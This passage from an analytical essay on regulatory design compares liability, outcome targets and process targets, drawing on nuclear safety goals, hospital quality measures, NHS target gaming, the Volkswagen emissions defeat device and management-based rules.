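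Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses both in a formula. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm an accident would do. Society is best off when the firm minimizes

x + p(x)·h

With q as the chance that victims sue successfully and y as the firm's assets, the firm instead minimizes

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

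An actor that cares only about money ignores any harm it would cause beyond the value of what it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Suppose the losses would be $2 billion, victims would certainly sue, and a safeguard costing $2 million a year would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year, so the utility should install it. But it would reduce the utility's own expected payments by only $500,000 a year, so a utility that cared only about money would not. Real losses can be far greater than in this example. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) puts the damage from the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant at $166 billion.

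A negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took too little care, does somewhat better. Installing the safeguard would then free the utility from all liability, which is worth 1% of $100 million, or $1 million a year. This is twice the incentive, but still less than the safeguard's $2 million cost.

Negligence rules judge conduct, as process targets do, but only after harm has occurred. Shavell points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that this makes them cheaper to enforce than regulation, since courts need not examine firms that have caused no harm. This saves money when accidents are common, but when disasters are rare, nobody examines most careless firms in any given decade, and any investigation comes too late to prevent the damage.

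The state can also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2004) notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such rules can improve firms' decisions but may exclude firms that have few assets but whose activities would be worthwhile. Insurance works best when the insurer can see what the firm does and set the premium accordingly. An insurer can easily check whether a utility has bought a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well it trains its operators. Compulsory insurance therefore shifts the job of judging conduct from the regulator to the insurer.

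Liability can still be useful alongside a standard. In Shavell's model, the regulator does not know each firm's risk and so sets one standard for all, which is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Liability gives the most dangerous firms a reason to exceed the standard, so using both is usually better than using either alone. But when firms' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds nothing to the standard's effect.

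### Surrogate outcomes in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators can't wait for disasters or be sure which precautions are sufficient, so they have used surrogate outcomes that describe events inside the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, set its safety goals in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) gives their history.

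The goals begin with the outcome. Living near a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to a person's life and health. The NRC made this more precise in two health objectives:

- For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

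Industry guidance for new reactor designs translates these into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. Nobody could check such numbers by counting deaths. If 100,000 people lived within ten miles, a plant exactly at the cancer limit would cause one cancer death every five years on average. About 200 of them would die of cancer each year anyway, and that number would vary by chance by about 14 in either direction.

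The NRC therefore uses two measures closer to the plant. *Core damage frequency* is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000. *Large early release frequency* covers accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before the people nearby can evacuate, with a benchmark of 1 in 100,000. A plant that meets the first benchmark also meets the second if its containment building fails early in no more than one core damage accident in ten. It then meets the objective for prompt deaths as long as such a release would kill, on average, fewer than 5% of the people within a mile, since 1 in 100,000 times 5% is 5 in 10 million.

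Core damage is also too rare for engineers to measure its frequency by counting accidents. A fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met the benchmark would have one accident per century on average, and by the rule of three, it would take 30,000 reactor-years without one to show that the benchmark had been met. So engineers calculate the frequency using *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the events that could start an accident, trace the combinations of failures that would let each event damage the core, and add up the probabilities.

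In one such sequence, with invented figures, a plant loses outside power about three times a century. Each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 30, and if both fail, there is a 30% chance that the operators won't restore power in time. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is 0.03 × (1/30)² × 0.3, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

With this calculation, an overseer can learn from frequent events. If the plant tests both generators monthly, it gets 120 results in five years. A failure rate of 1 in 30 would produce about 4 failures and a rate of 1 in 10 about 12, so the overseer can detect a badly maintained generator long before it contributes to an accident.

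But the answer depends on the model as well as the data. Squaring 1/30 assumes that the generators fail independently. If one failure in ten came from a cause that disabled both, such as a flood, the probability of both failing would be nearly four times as high, and five years of routine tests might never reveal the shared cause. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators. A report for the NRC by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) addressed the questions that such accidents raised about a method that is "at heart" based on modelling.

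The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned about these limits from the start. In 1987 it said that nobody could calculate the risk precisely, citing uncertain data, poorly understood physics and "inevitable incompleteness" among the reasons. It also wanted a separate objective for how well a plant is operated, because the models mostly covered its design. The Commission agreed that operation was vital but said it could not be quantified in the same way. The calculated risk was therefore a poor measure of how well a plant was operated, which the operator controls more than almost anyone else.

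Partly for such reasons, the Commission decided in 1990 not to use the numerical objectives as licensing requirements. Plants must follow rules on design, testing, operation and maintenance, and the NRC uses the safety goals mainly to judge whether those rules are good enough. It also uses the two benchmarks when a plant asks to change its licence. A plant above either benchmark should propose only changes that do not increase the corresponding risk.

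Past accidents give some reason to be cautious about the calculated numbers. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts 10 core damage events worldwide in more than 19,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,900. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. Estimates depend on which accidents count, but both rates are well above 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If every reactor had met that benchmark, the expected number of events by then would have been about two, and ten would have been extremely unlikely.

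So reactors as a whole have been more dangerous than the benchmark. But the world's record includes old and very different designs, so it doesn't show that the calculations for a particular American plant today are wrong. Visualizing Energy considers the present risk significantly lower than the simple average. Regulators wanted a surrogate because the record can't show whether any one plant meets the benchmark.

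The goals also cover deaths but leave out some other kinds of harm, including land contamination. NRC staff noted in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much harm contamination could do, and they raised the subject again in 2000 and after Fukushima. The safety goals stayed the same each time, although the Commission approved updates to its cost-benefit guidance after Fukushima.

In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, an optional set of rules for new reactors that gives the models more weight. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, applicants propose their own risk measures and performance objectives, and risk assessment becomes central rather than mostly supplementary. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that applicants must also demonstrate defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. Breakthrough Institute's *Part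 53* objects that the rules give no single, transparent standard of acceptable safety. If so, some of the gain in accountability is lost, because the regulator must judge the applicant's chosen measure and model before judging the reactor.

### Blame, correction and enforcement

Besides being faster, judging what actors do makes it clearer who is responsible. Mant and Hicks observe that however well researchers adjust death rates, someone can always plausibly attribute a high rate to something other than the hospital's care. It is harder to excuse a hospital that failed to give aspirin to patients who needed it.

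The problem is also easier to correct. When an audit finds too little use of a drug, "the area for action is clear", as Mant and Hicks put it. When a hospital has a high death rate, its managers have to examine the process anyway to find out which part of the care is causing it.

Rules about conduct are also easier to enforce, because the penalties can be small enough for firms to pay. The utility that would not spend $2 million a year on a safeguard would find it cheaper to install one if inspectors noticed a missing safeguard in half of all years and fined the utility just over $4 million each time. The safeguard reduces the yearly chance of an accident by only half a percentage point, so a penalty that applied only after an accident would have to exceed $400 million to have the same effect, and the utility has only $100 million. An inspector can also order the utility to install the safeguard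 before anyone is hurt.

These advantages depend on accurate records. People can easily record a check that nobody made, as the irregular breath tests in New Zealand showed, whereas a death is hard to hide. Some of the time saved by measuring conduct therefore has to go into auditing the records.

The main objection is that a target can be easy to judge and still be wrong. Mant and Hicks could treat drug use as a sign of good care only because large trials had shown that the drugs save lives. Even so, hospitals' process scores often predict their patients' survival poorly. Mant and Hicks also discuss intravenous magnesium, which an earlier pooled analysis of several trials had suggested might help heart attack patients. Later, larger trials did not support this. An audit of magnesium use could have distinguished between hospitals within weeks, with clear blame and an obvious remedy, but giving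 more patients magnesium would probably not have saved lives.

Doctors discovered the mistake about magnesium because heart attacks are common enough for trials with thousands of patients. Core melts are too rare for such trials. When disasters are rare, an overseer has the most reason to set targets for what firms do but is least able to learn from outcomes that those targets were wrong.

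## What targets on activity fail to show

An organisation can meet a target for its own work while the outcome stays the same. This has four common causes. The work may never have had much effect on the outcome, or people may have recorded steps they did not take. They may have met the target by taking time from equally important work. Or the work may once have predicted the outcome well but no longer does, because conditions have changed or people now know that someone is counting. The activity figures look equally good in every case, so an overseer needs other evidence to tell which cause applies.

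### Heart attack care that barely predicts survival

The heart attack drugs that Mant and Hicks proposed to audit save lives, and American agencies later published how often hospitals gave them. *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) compares those figures with deaths at 962 hospitals in 2002 and 2003. The process measures covered aspirin, beta blockers, ACE inhibitors, advice to stop smoking, and how quickly patients received treatment to reopen a blocked artery. The outcome was the 30-day death rate among patients aged 66 or older, adjusted for how ill they were. Several measures correlated significantly with death rates, but together they explained only 6.0% of the variation in death rates between hospitals.

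That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. If process scores and survival rates both followed bell curves, a hospital in the better half for process would have about a 58% chance of being in the better half for survival, compared with 50% by chance.

The drugs may work well despite the low figure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that full use of the drugs lowers the death rate by 5 percentage points, and that hospitals' use of them has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Differences in drug use would then produce a standard deviation of 0.5 points in death rates. If the overall standard deviation in death rates is 2 points, drug use explains (0.5/2)², or about 6%, of the variance. A hospital that went from no use to full use would still prevent 5 deaths per 100 patients.

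A good score shows that patients received aspirin, but it is weak evidence that they were more likely to survive than patients elsewhere. It is also a poor guide to the rest of their care. Hospitals that did well on one drug tended to do well on the others, but giving the drugs was less closely related to reopening arteries quickly. *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* therefore recommends measuring death rates as well as a wider range of processes.

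### A checklist that changed care but not health

A trial can show what happens when someone deliberately raises a process score, which a comparison of hospitals cannot. The BetterBirth trial tested this in 120 government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, India. In *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) describe matching the facilities in pairs and choosing one of each pair at random. Birth attendants at the chosen facilities received eight months of coaching in a World Health Organization checklist of 28 practices, such as washing hands and giving oxytocin just after the birth to reduce bleeding.

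Independent nurses watched births in 15 of the pairs and recorded 18 of the practices. The researchers also found out what had happened to 157,145 mothers and their babies a week after the birth, mostly by telephone.

| | Coached facilities | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Practices performed, 2 months after the start | 73% | 42% |
| Practices performed, 12 months after the start (4 months after coaching ended) | 62% | 44% |
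| Births followed within 7 days by a death or a severe complication for the mother | 15.1% | 15.3% |

Coaching greatly improved the care but made no significant difference to any of the health outcomes. The estimate is less precise than one would expect from the number of births, because outcomes varied up to tenfold between facilities. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction in deaths and complications to an 18% increase, so it includes the 15% reduction the researchers had hoped for. The trial therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit.

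Semrau and colleagues reject the conclusion that the practices are useless, since each has its own supporting evidence. They suggest that some practices did not become common enough to improve health. Even with coaching, attendants followed proper hand hygiene in only 35% of births. They placed 79% of babies against the mother's skin but kept only 19% there for an hour. Attendants also measured blood pressure more often, which helps the mother only if someone acts on the reading, but they did not give more magnesium sulphate, the drug that prevents seizures in women whose blood pressure is dangerously high. Other possible explanations include attendants' technical skill, the quality of medicines, mothers' nutrition, and the care available to women who needed a larger hospital. More coaching might not have helped. *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*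 (Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2020) found that more frequent coaching was associated with better adherence but not with better health.

A later analysis of the same trial makes the result more puzzling. *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* (Semrau, Miller and colleagues, 2020) linked the care in 3,274 observed births to what happened to each baby. Each additional practice was associated with 22% lower odds that a baby born alive would die within a week. At 12 months, attendants in the coached facilities were performing about three more of the 18 practices per birth than attendants in the other facilities. If each additional practice had caused the 22% reduction, three would have cut the odds of death by about half, but the trial found no significant reduction.

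The number of practices is probably partly a sign of something else, such as a well-run facility or an easy birth. Attendants may also do less because a baby is already dying. For example, 61.5 per 1,000 babies died among those who were not weighed, compared with 20.7 per 1,000 among those who were, but weighing a baby does not save its life. A measure can predict an outcome well and still be a poor target, because raising it does not change whatever made it a good predictor.

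Mohanan and colleagues found almost the reverse in Karnataka, where haemorrhage fell but scores for following the guidelines did not measurably rise. In both cases, the process score poorly reflected how patients fared.

### Steps that hospitals completed on paper

The BetterBirth observers saw attendants carry out the extra steps, but the government of Ontario, Canada, relied on its hospitals' own reports. From July 2010 it required the hospitals to publish the share of operations in which staff used a surgical safety checklist. A World Health Organization study had reported in 2009 that such a checklist cut complications from 11.0% of operations to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%.

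*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared patients at 101 hospitals in a three-month period before each hospital adopted a surgical safety checklist (109,341 operations) and a three-month period after (106,370 operations). The hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after June of that year. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death within 30 days or before leaving hospital went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

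Such a large study would easily have detected a halving of deaths, but it could have missed a smaller effect. The confidence interval for the odds of death includes reductions of up to 20%. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and the checklist caused it, the checklist prevented about 64 deaths in three months, which would be a very large benefit for a few minutes' work per operation. But the study had no control group, so it can't separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes in surgery.

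One possible reason for the disappointing result is that staff often ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist is meant to prompt. An operating-room nurse at the same hospital often recorded whether a team had completed the checklist. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the reported figures in an editorial published with the study. In one Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a complete checklist, but Urbach and colleagues attribute much of that pattern to selection, since teams probably skip steps more often when a patient is in danger.

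The checklist may also be less effective than the early studies suggested. Hospitals that volunteer for a study may try harder, and journals are more likely to publish successes. Several of the programmes that worked best included team training, which Ontario did not require. Without independent observation of operating rooms, nobody can say how much of the disappointing result came from false or careless records and how much from a weak checklist. Better enforcement would fix the records but not a weak checklist.

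### English hospitals under star ratings

From 2001, England's Department of Health gave each hospital, ambulance service and other organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) an annual star rating based on about 50 measures. A few key targets, mainly for waiting times, counted most. Managers of badly rated organisations faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet production planning.

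The NHS reported large improvements on its main targets, and investigators found gaming or false records behind some of each.

| Target | Reported improvement | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend less than 4 hours in the department | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some patients waited in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
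| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | The slowest services rose from about 40% to nearly 70% in three years | A third of services had "corrected" response times to under 8 minutes |
| Nobody waits more than 12 months for planned admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003 | Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records |

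Some gaming involved no false records. The multitasking theory predicts that people will neglect work that earns them nothing. The eye department of one major hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The waiting times that the hospital reported could all have been correct. The harm came to light because staff filled in clinical incident forms for all patients, including those outside the target.

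Bevan and Hood use several kinds of evidence to separate real improvement from gaming, including patient surveys. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. The gap suggests that the official figures were too favourable. However, the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waiting times did improve, though by less than the hospitals claimed.

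Misreporting can also show up in the distribution of the data. Genuine ambulance response times should become gradually less common beyond six or seven minutes. Some services' records instead had a spike at eight minutes and few times just above it, which strongly implies that someone had reclassified journeys of between eight and nine minutes. Auditors who spot-checked waiting-time records at 41 NHS hospital trusts found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

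Elsewhere in the United Kingdom, governments did not publish ratings to shame hospitals or tie direct penalties to them. In March 2003, when England reported almost no waits of more than 12 months for planned admission, the share of patients waiting that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waits there had not generally improved. The comparison is good evidence that England's targets changed something, but English hospitals had much more reason to falsify their figures.

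Nobody systematically audited the data, and Bevan and Hood conclude that the extent of genuine improvement is unknown. Later judgements were more favourable. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care. LSE, where Bevan taught, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as saying there was "no doubt" that the system had reduced waiting times.

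Shorter waits were valuable in themselves, but they were little indication of the quality of treatment. One study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. A trust could earn three stars while one of its departments was dangerously bad.

### Links that weaken over time

The British government tried to control inflation in the 1980s with targets for the money supply, which had seemed to predict it. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded from this failure that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control, because people change their behavior when they know what the data are for. This rule is now known as Goodhart's law.

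Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A public inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths in doctors' practices, and a test on historical data showed that such monitoring would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman did not know at the time that anyone would use the data this way. He seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so Bevan and Hood expect he would have kept his numbers below any published threshold. A test on old records therefore overstates how well a measure will work as a target.

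The link between an activity and its outcome can also weaken without any gaming. In the invented heart attack example, drug use explained 6% of the variation in death rates because hospitals differed a lot in how much they used the drugs. If nearly all hospitals increased their use, and the standard deviation in use fell from 10 percentage points to 3, drug use would explain only about 0.5% of the variation. The measure would no longer help anyone choose a hospital, even though the drugs worked as well as before.

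In other cases the treatment becomes outdated. Many hospitals now reopen a blocked artery with a balloon and a stent instead of a clot-dissolving drug. An audit that still counted how many patients received the drug would penalise hospitals for adopting the better treatment.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Moving the target closer to the outcome does not prevent gaming. American rules limit how much nitrogen oxide a diesel car may emit and let the manufacturer choose the technology. Regulators checked compliance mainly with a laboratory test that followed a set pattern of driving. Volkswagen's cars passed, but the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the company had installed software in about 590,000 cars that detected the test and turned the full emission controls on only then. In normal driving, some models emitted up to 40 times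 the legal limit.

Volkswagen's software could detect the emissions test because the test was predictable. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the official notice of violation lists the signs the software used, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Volkswagen evaded the standard for about seven years. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that the software was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the cars' emissions in use.

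Regulators had seen similar cheating in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to pass the official test and then pollute more on long highway drives. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash put the excess emissions at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers settled for $83 million, or less than $83 a ton. Volkswagen's criminal penalty alone was $2.8 billion, about $4,700 per car, but it came too late to deter the company.

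Coglianese and Nash conclude that a rule about results is only as good as the test regulators use to check it. People want clean air, but regulators rewarded a surrogate outcome, the emissions reading from a laboratory test. That reading represented road emissions only as long as cars performed the same way in the laboratory and on the road.

In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on legal questions behind about 1.6 million claims against other carmakers. According to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), the judge rejected the argument that a car's emissions should be nearly the same in and out of the test. Claimants must prove that the manufacturer intended the car to behave differently when it detects the test. The court found devices designed to do this in various Mercedes, Peugeot and Citroën vehicles but in none of the sampled Fords, Renaults or Nissans. If the ruling survives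 the likely appeals, a car can legally emit much more on the road than in the laboratory as long as nobody designed it to detect the test.

### Recovering the lost information

An overseer can keep a target on activity and also publish the outcome, with no penalty for poor results. This reveals cases like BetterBirth, in which the activity increases but the outcome does not improve. The overseer should not expect publication alone to improve performance. From 1996, ambulance services in England had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but their performance improved greatly only after the target began to count towards star ratings.

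Publishing results can also feel like a penalty to the people named. About 2% of patients die in the heart operations for which surgeons' results are most often compared. A surgeon of average skill who performs 100 such operations a year should expect two deaths, but has about a one-in-three chance of three or more. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates makes surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who may have the most to gain. Publishing results for a whole region, or averaged over several years, reduces the pressure on surgeons but makes it harder to find a bad one.

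In Karnataka, Mohanan and colleagues dealt with the same temptation more directly. Their contracts became void if a provider turned away risky patients. They surveyed the surrounding population to check, and found no sign that providers had done so.

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether doing more of an activity improves the outcome. Governments often miss chances to run one cheaply. Ontario's hospitals adopted the surgical checklist at different times over more than two years. If the province had chosen the order at random, researchers could have compared hospitals that had the checklist with those still waiting for it. Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no randomised trial had yet shown that surgical checklists work, although such trials were feasible.

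Trials have limits even when deaths are fairly common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in surgical deaths from 0.71% to 0.65%, researchers would need about 295,000 operations in each group, nearly three times as many as in the Ontario study. They would need even more to allow for similarities between patients at the same hospital. For disasters as rare as core melts, researchers can test only whether a safeguard affects a surrogate, such as the failure rate of a backup generator. Trial results also become less reliable as conditions change, so an overseer should repeat the test now and then. Repeat trials are affordable for a common treatment but rarely for a whole programme like BetterBirth, which needed about 42 coaching visits to each of 60 facilities.

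Random audits are better suited to dealing with false records and predictable tests. Bevan and Hood recommend publishing the rules of assessment in advance but keeping its timing and details uncertain, just as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. They also recommend visiting in person, partly because staff talk to visitors. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia which found that a staff member nearly always gave inspectors a useful tip-off. Staff at Bristol Royal Infirmary, where many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s, were distressed by what was happening, and a visitor might have learned of it sooner than someone studying statistics.

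The spot checks at 41 English trusts show that audits can find misreporting. It is less certain how much misreporting they prevent, and Bevan and Hood claim only that their proposals could plausibly reduce gaming. If auditors visit one organisation in ten each year, the penalty needed to deter a false record is more than ten times the organisation's gain from it, assuming that a visit always detects the falsehood. An audit also needs evidence that the organisation does not control, such as patients' own accounts or emissions measured on the road. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. But an audit of records would not have helped in the BetterBirth facilities, because attendants there did perform the extra steps.

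Overseers should also be willing to drop a measure, though a fading correlation is not enough reason by itself. The number of childbirth practices that attendants completed still predicted which babies would survive, even after a trial had failed to show that raising it saved lives, so an overseer has reason to stop rewarding that score and look for what is missing. Use of heart attack drugs could stop predicting deaths simply because every hospital gave them. That practice would still be worth protecting, and a practice can decline once all attention is removed from it. BetterBirth attendants gave oxytocin soon after delivery in 79.5% of births while coaches were visiting twice a week, but in only 53.9% four months after the visits ended.

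## How regulators choose between prescribing means and requiring results

A regulator that wants fewer chemical explosions can tell every firm which valves to install. It can instead limit how much gas a plant may leak and let the firm decide how to stay under the limit. Or it can make each firm study its own plant, write a safety plan and keep records to show that it follows the plan. Coglianese and Lazer sort such rules by whether they bear on a firm's actions, its results or its planning:

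- A *prescriptive rule* names the specific technology or action a firm must use.
- A *performance-based rule* names a result a firm must reach and leaves the means to the firm.
- A *management-based rule* requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan against them and document that it did.

A management-based rule sets a process target. A performance-based rule sets a target for an outcome or for a surrogate outcome, such as the result of the emissions test that Volkswagen cheated on. A prescriptive rule can set an output target, such as installing a valve, or a process target, such as inspecting the valve every month.

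### Two questions about an industry

If regulators could learn everything and enforce anything at no cost, all three kinds of rule would work equally well. The choice therefore depends on which information is expensive to get. Coglianese and Lazer assume that it usually costs a firm less than it costs the government to work out how to reduce the harm the firm does. But the firm has little reason to do that work, or to tell the government what it learns.

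Regulators first ask whether they can measure results cheaply. If they can, a performance-based rule is practical, and each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. The measurement can be indirect. For example, a regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns.

The choice also depends on whether the firms are alike and their technology is stable. If both are true, the regulator can identify one good method and require everyone to use it. If firms differ, the same method will cost some of them too much and do little good at others. If technology changes quickly, as it does at AI developers, the rule will soon be out of date even if it covers only a handful of similar firms.

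| | Firms alike and stable | Firms varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Prescriptive or performance-based | Performance-based |
| Results costly to measure | Prescriptive | Management-based |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the regulator doesn't know what firms should do and can't tell from the results whether they did it. Prendergast advises paying for results when the agent knows best, but here the regulator can't see the results well enough to reward them. It can, however, make firms use their own knowledge by requiring them to look for risks and write down what they will do about them.

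The case for management-based rules is partly an argument by elimination, and the failure of the other two kinds of rule does not prove that this kind works. Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of management-based rules "just potential". They also point out that regulators who find it hard to measure results or prescribe technology may find it just as hard to recognise good management.

### A firm that plans and does nothing

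Whether a management-based rule works depends on how firms respond to it, which Coglianese and Lazer model in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs Cp. If it does not plan, it faces an expected penalty P1, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If it does plan, it learns M, its own net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. It can then carry out the plan or face an expected penalty P2 for ignoring it. The firm ends up with

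- −P1 if it does not plan
- M − Cp if it plans and carries out the plan
- −P2 − Cp if it plans and does nothing

A firm that has a plan will carry it out only if the payoff, M, is greater than −P2. Before planning, the firm knows only the expected payoff, E(M). What the regulator has to enforce depends on what the firm would do without penalties.

| Does planning look worthwhile to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
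|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last row is probably the most common. In that situation, a regulator that enforces only planning will get plans and little else. For example, suppose a plan costs a chemical firm $50,000. The firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $200,000. Otherwise it will reveal only a safeguard that would cost the firm $300,000 and spare its neighbours $1 million of harm. The expected saving of $20,000 is less than the cost of the plan, so the firm would not plan voluntarily.

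Now let P1 be $100,000 and P2 be $20,000, since inspectors can easily notice a missing plan but rarely notice that a firm has ignored one. Planning costs the firm $50,000, minus the expected saving of $20,000, plus a 90% chance of the $20,000 penalty. The total is $48,000, which is less than $100,000, so the firm plans. Nine times out of ten it finds the costly safeguard and does not carry out the plan, because the safeguard would cost $300,000 and the penalty is only $20,000. In those cases the regulator can report full compliance with the planning rule even though the neighbours are no safer.

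To get the safeguard installed, the regulator has to raise P2, the expected penalty for ignoring a plan, above $300,000. The firm would then expect planning to cost it $300,000 in total, so it will skip the plan unless P1, the expected penalty for not having one, also exceeds $300,000. If inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing an ignored plan, the fine for ignoring it must be more than $6 million.

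Enforcing the plan can also discourage firms from looking for problems. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, so it will plan voluntarily if that costs less than $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a problem that the regulator would force it to spend $2 million on, the expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, and the firm would prefer not to look.

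A firm required to write a plan can protect itself more cheaply by leaving out an expensive safeguard. The regulator therefore needs staff who can tell whether a plan is good or just convenient for the firm. It also needs to base how often it visits on what the plan promises. An occasional visit can confirm that a food plant has bought refrigeration equipment, but a plant may clean its work surfaces properly only when an inspector is there.

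### Single causes and whole risks

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, compared types of safety rule in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), at the request of the country's pipeline regulator. The committee included Coglianese, so the book is not an independent check on the earlier analysis. It distinguishes rules that specify means from rules that specify ends, and adds a distinction between rules that address one cause of harm ("micro") and rules that address the whole risk ("macro"). The second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, defines the types, and pipelines provide an example of each.

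| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| One component | *Micro-means*: run a low-voltage current through steel pipe to stop corrosion | *Micro-ends*: keep pressure below a limit that a formula sets |
| Whole risk | *Macro-means*: run a programme to find and manage the pipeline's risks | *Macro-ends*: pay for the harm if the pipeline spills |

Engineers understand corrosion in steel pipes well, and an electric current prevents it under a wide range of conditions, so the regulator requires the current. A safe pressure depends on the type of steel, the thickness of the wall and how the manufacturer made the pipe. The regulator therefore sets a formula that accounts for all three and leaves the designer free to choose the combination.

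Damage by people digging near a pipe is harder to control by either method, because it depends on what surrounds the pipe. The regulator requires every operator to take part in a call-before-you-dig system. It also requires each operator to write its own damage prevention programme, which might include patrols, protective casings or publicity, depending on whether the pipe runs through a town or a field.

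The grid also shows that "performance-based" is a misleading name for some rules. The pipeline regulator uses the term for its requirement that operators run risk management programmes, because operators can choose their own safety measures. But they don't have to achieve a specific result. An operator could comply fully and still have a rupture, so the name may lead people to think the regulator demands more than it does.

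Rules that require results can also leave firms less freedom than they appear to. When the Environmental Protection Agency cut one of its limits on engine emissions by nearly 90% in 2007, most manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else available at the time would meet the limit. The National Academies observe that, in the short run, the limit had much the same effect as a rule prescribing the converters.

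### Rules for accidents that are rare and severe

Prescriptive rules work on causes the regulator already knows. But a severe accident often begins with several small failures, each harmless alone, that combine in a way peculiar to one site, and no regulator can list all such combinations in advance. Disasters are also too rare for the regulator to judge firms by them. The National Academies therefore recommend management-based rules mainly as a backstop for the risk that remains after other rules have addressed the known causes. Management-based rules are based on the assumption that constant attention makes a disaster less likely, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically".

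The US government adopted this combination for offshore oil after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Investigators criticised the existing rules for dealing with risks one at a time, and critics said the rules had encouraged operators to think in terms of checklists. The government kept many detailed rules and also required every operator to run a safety and environmental management system.

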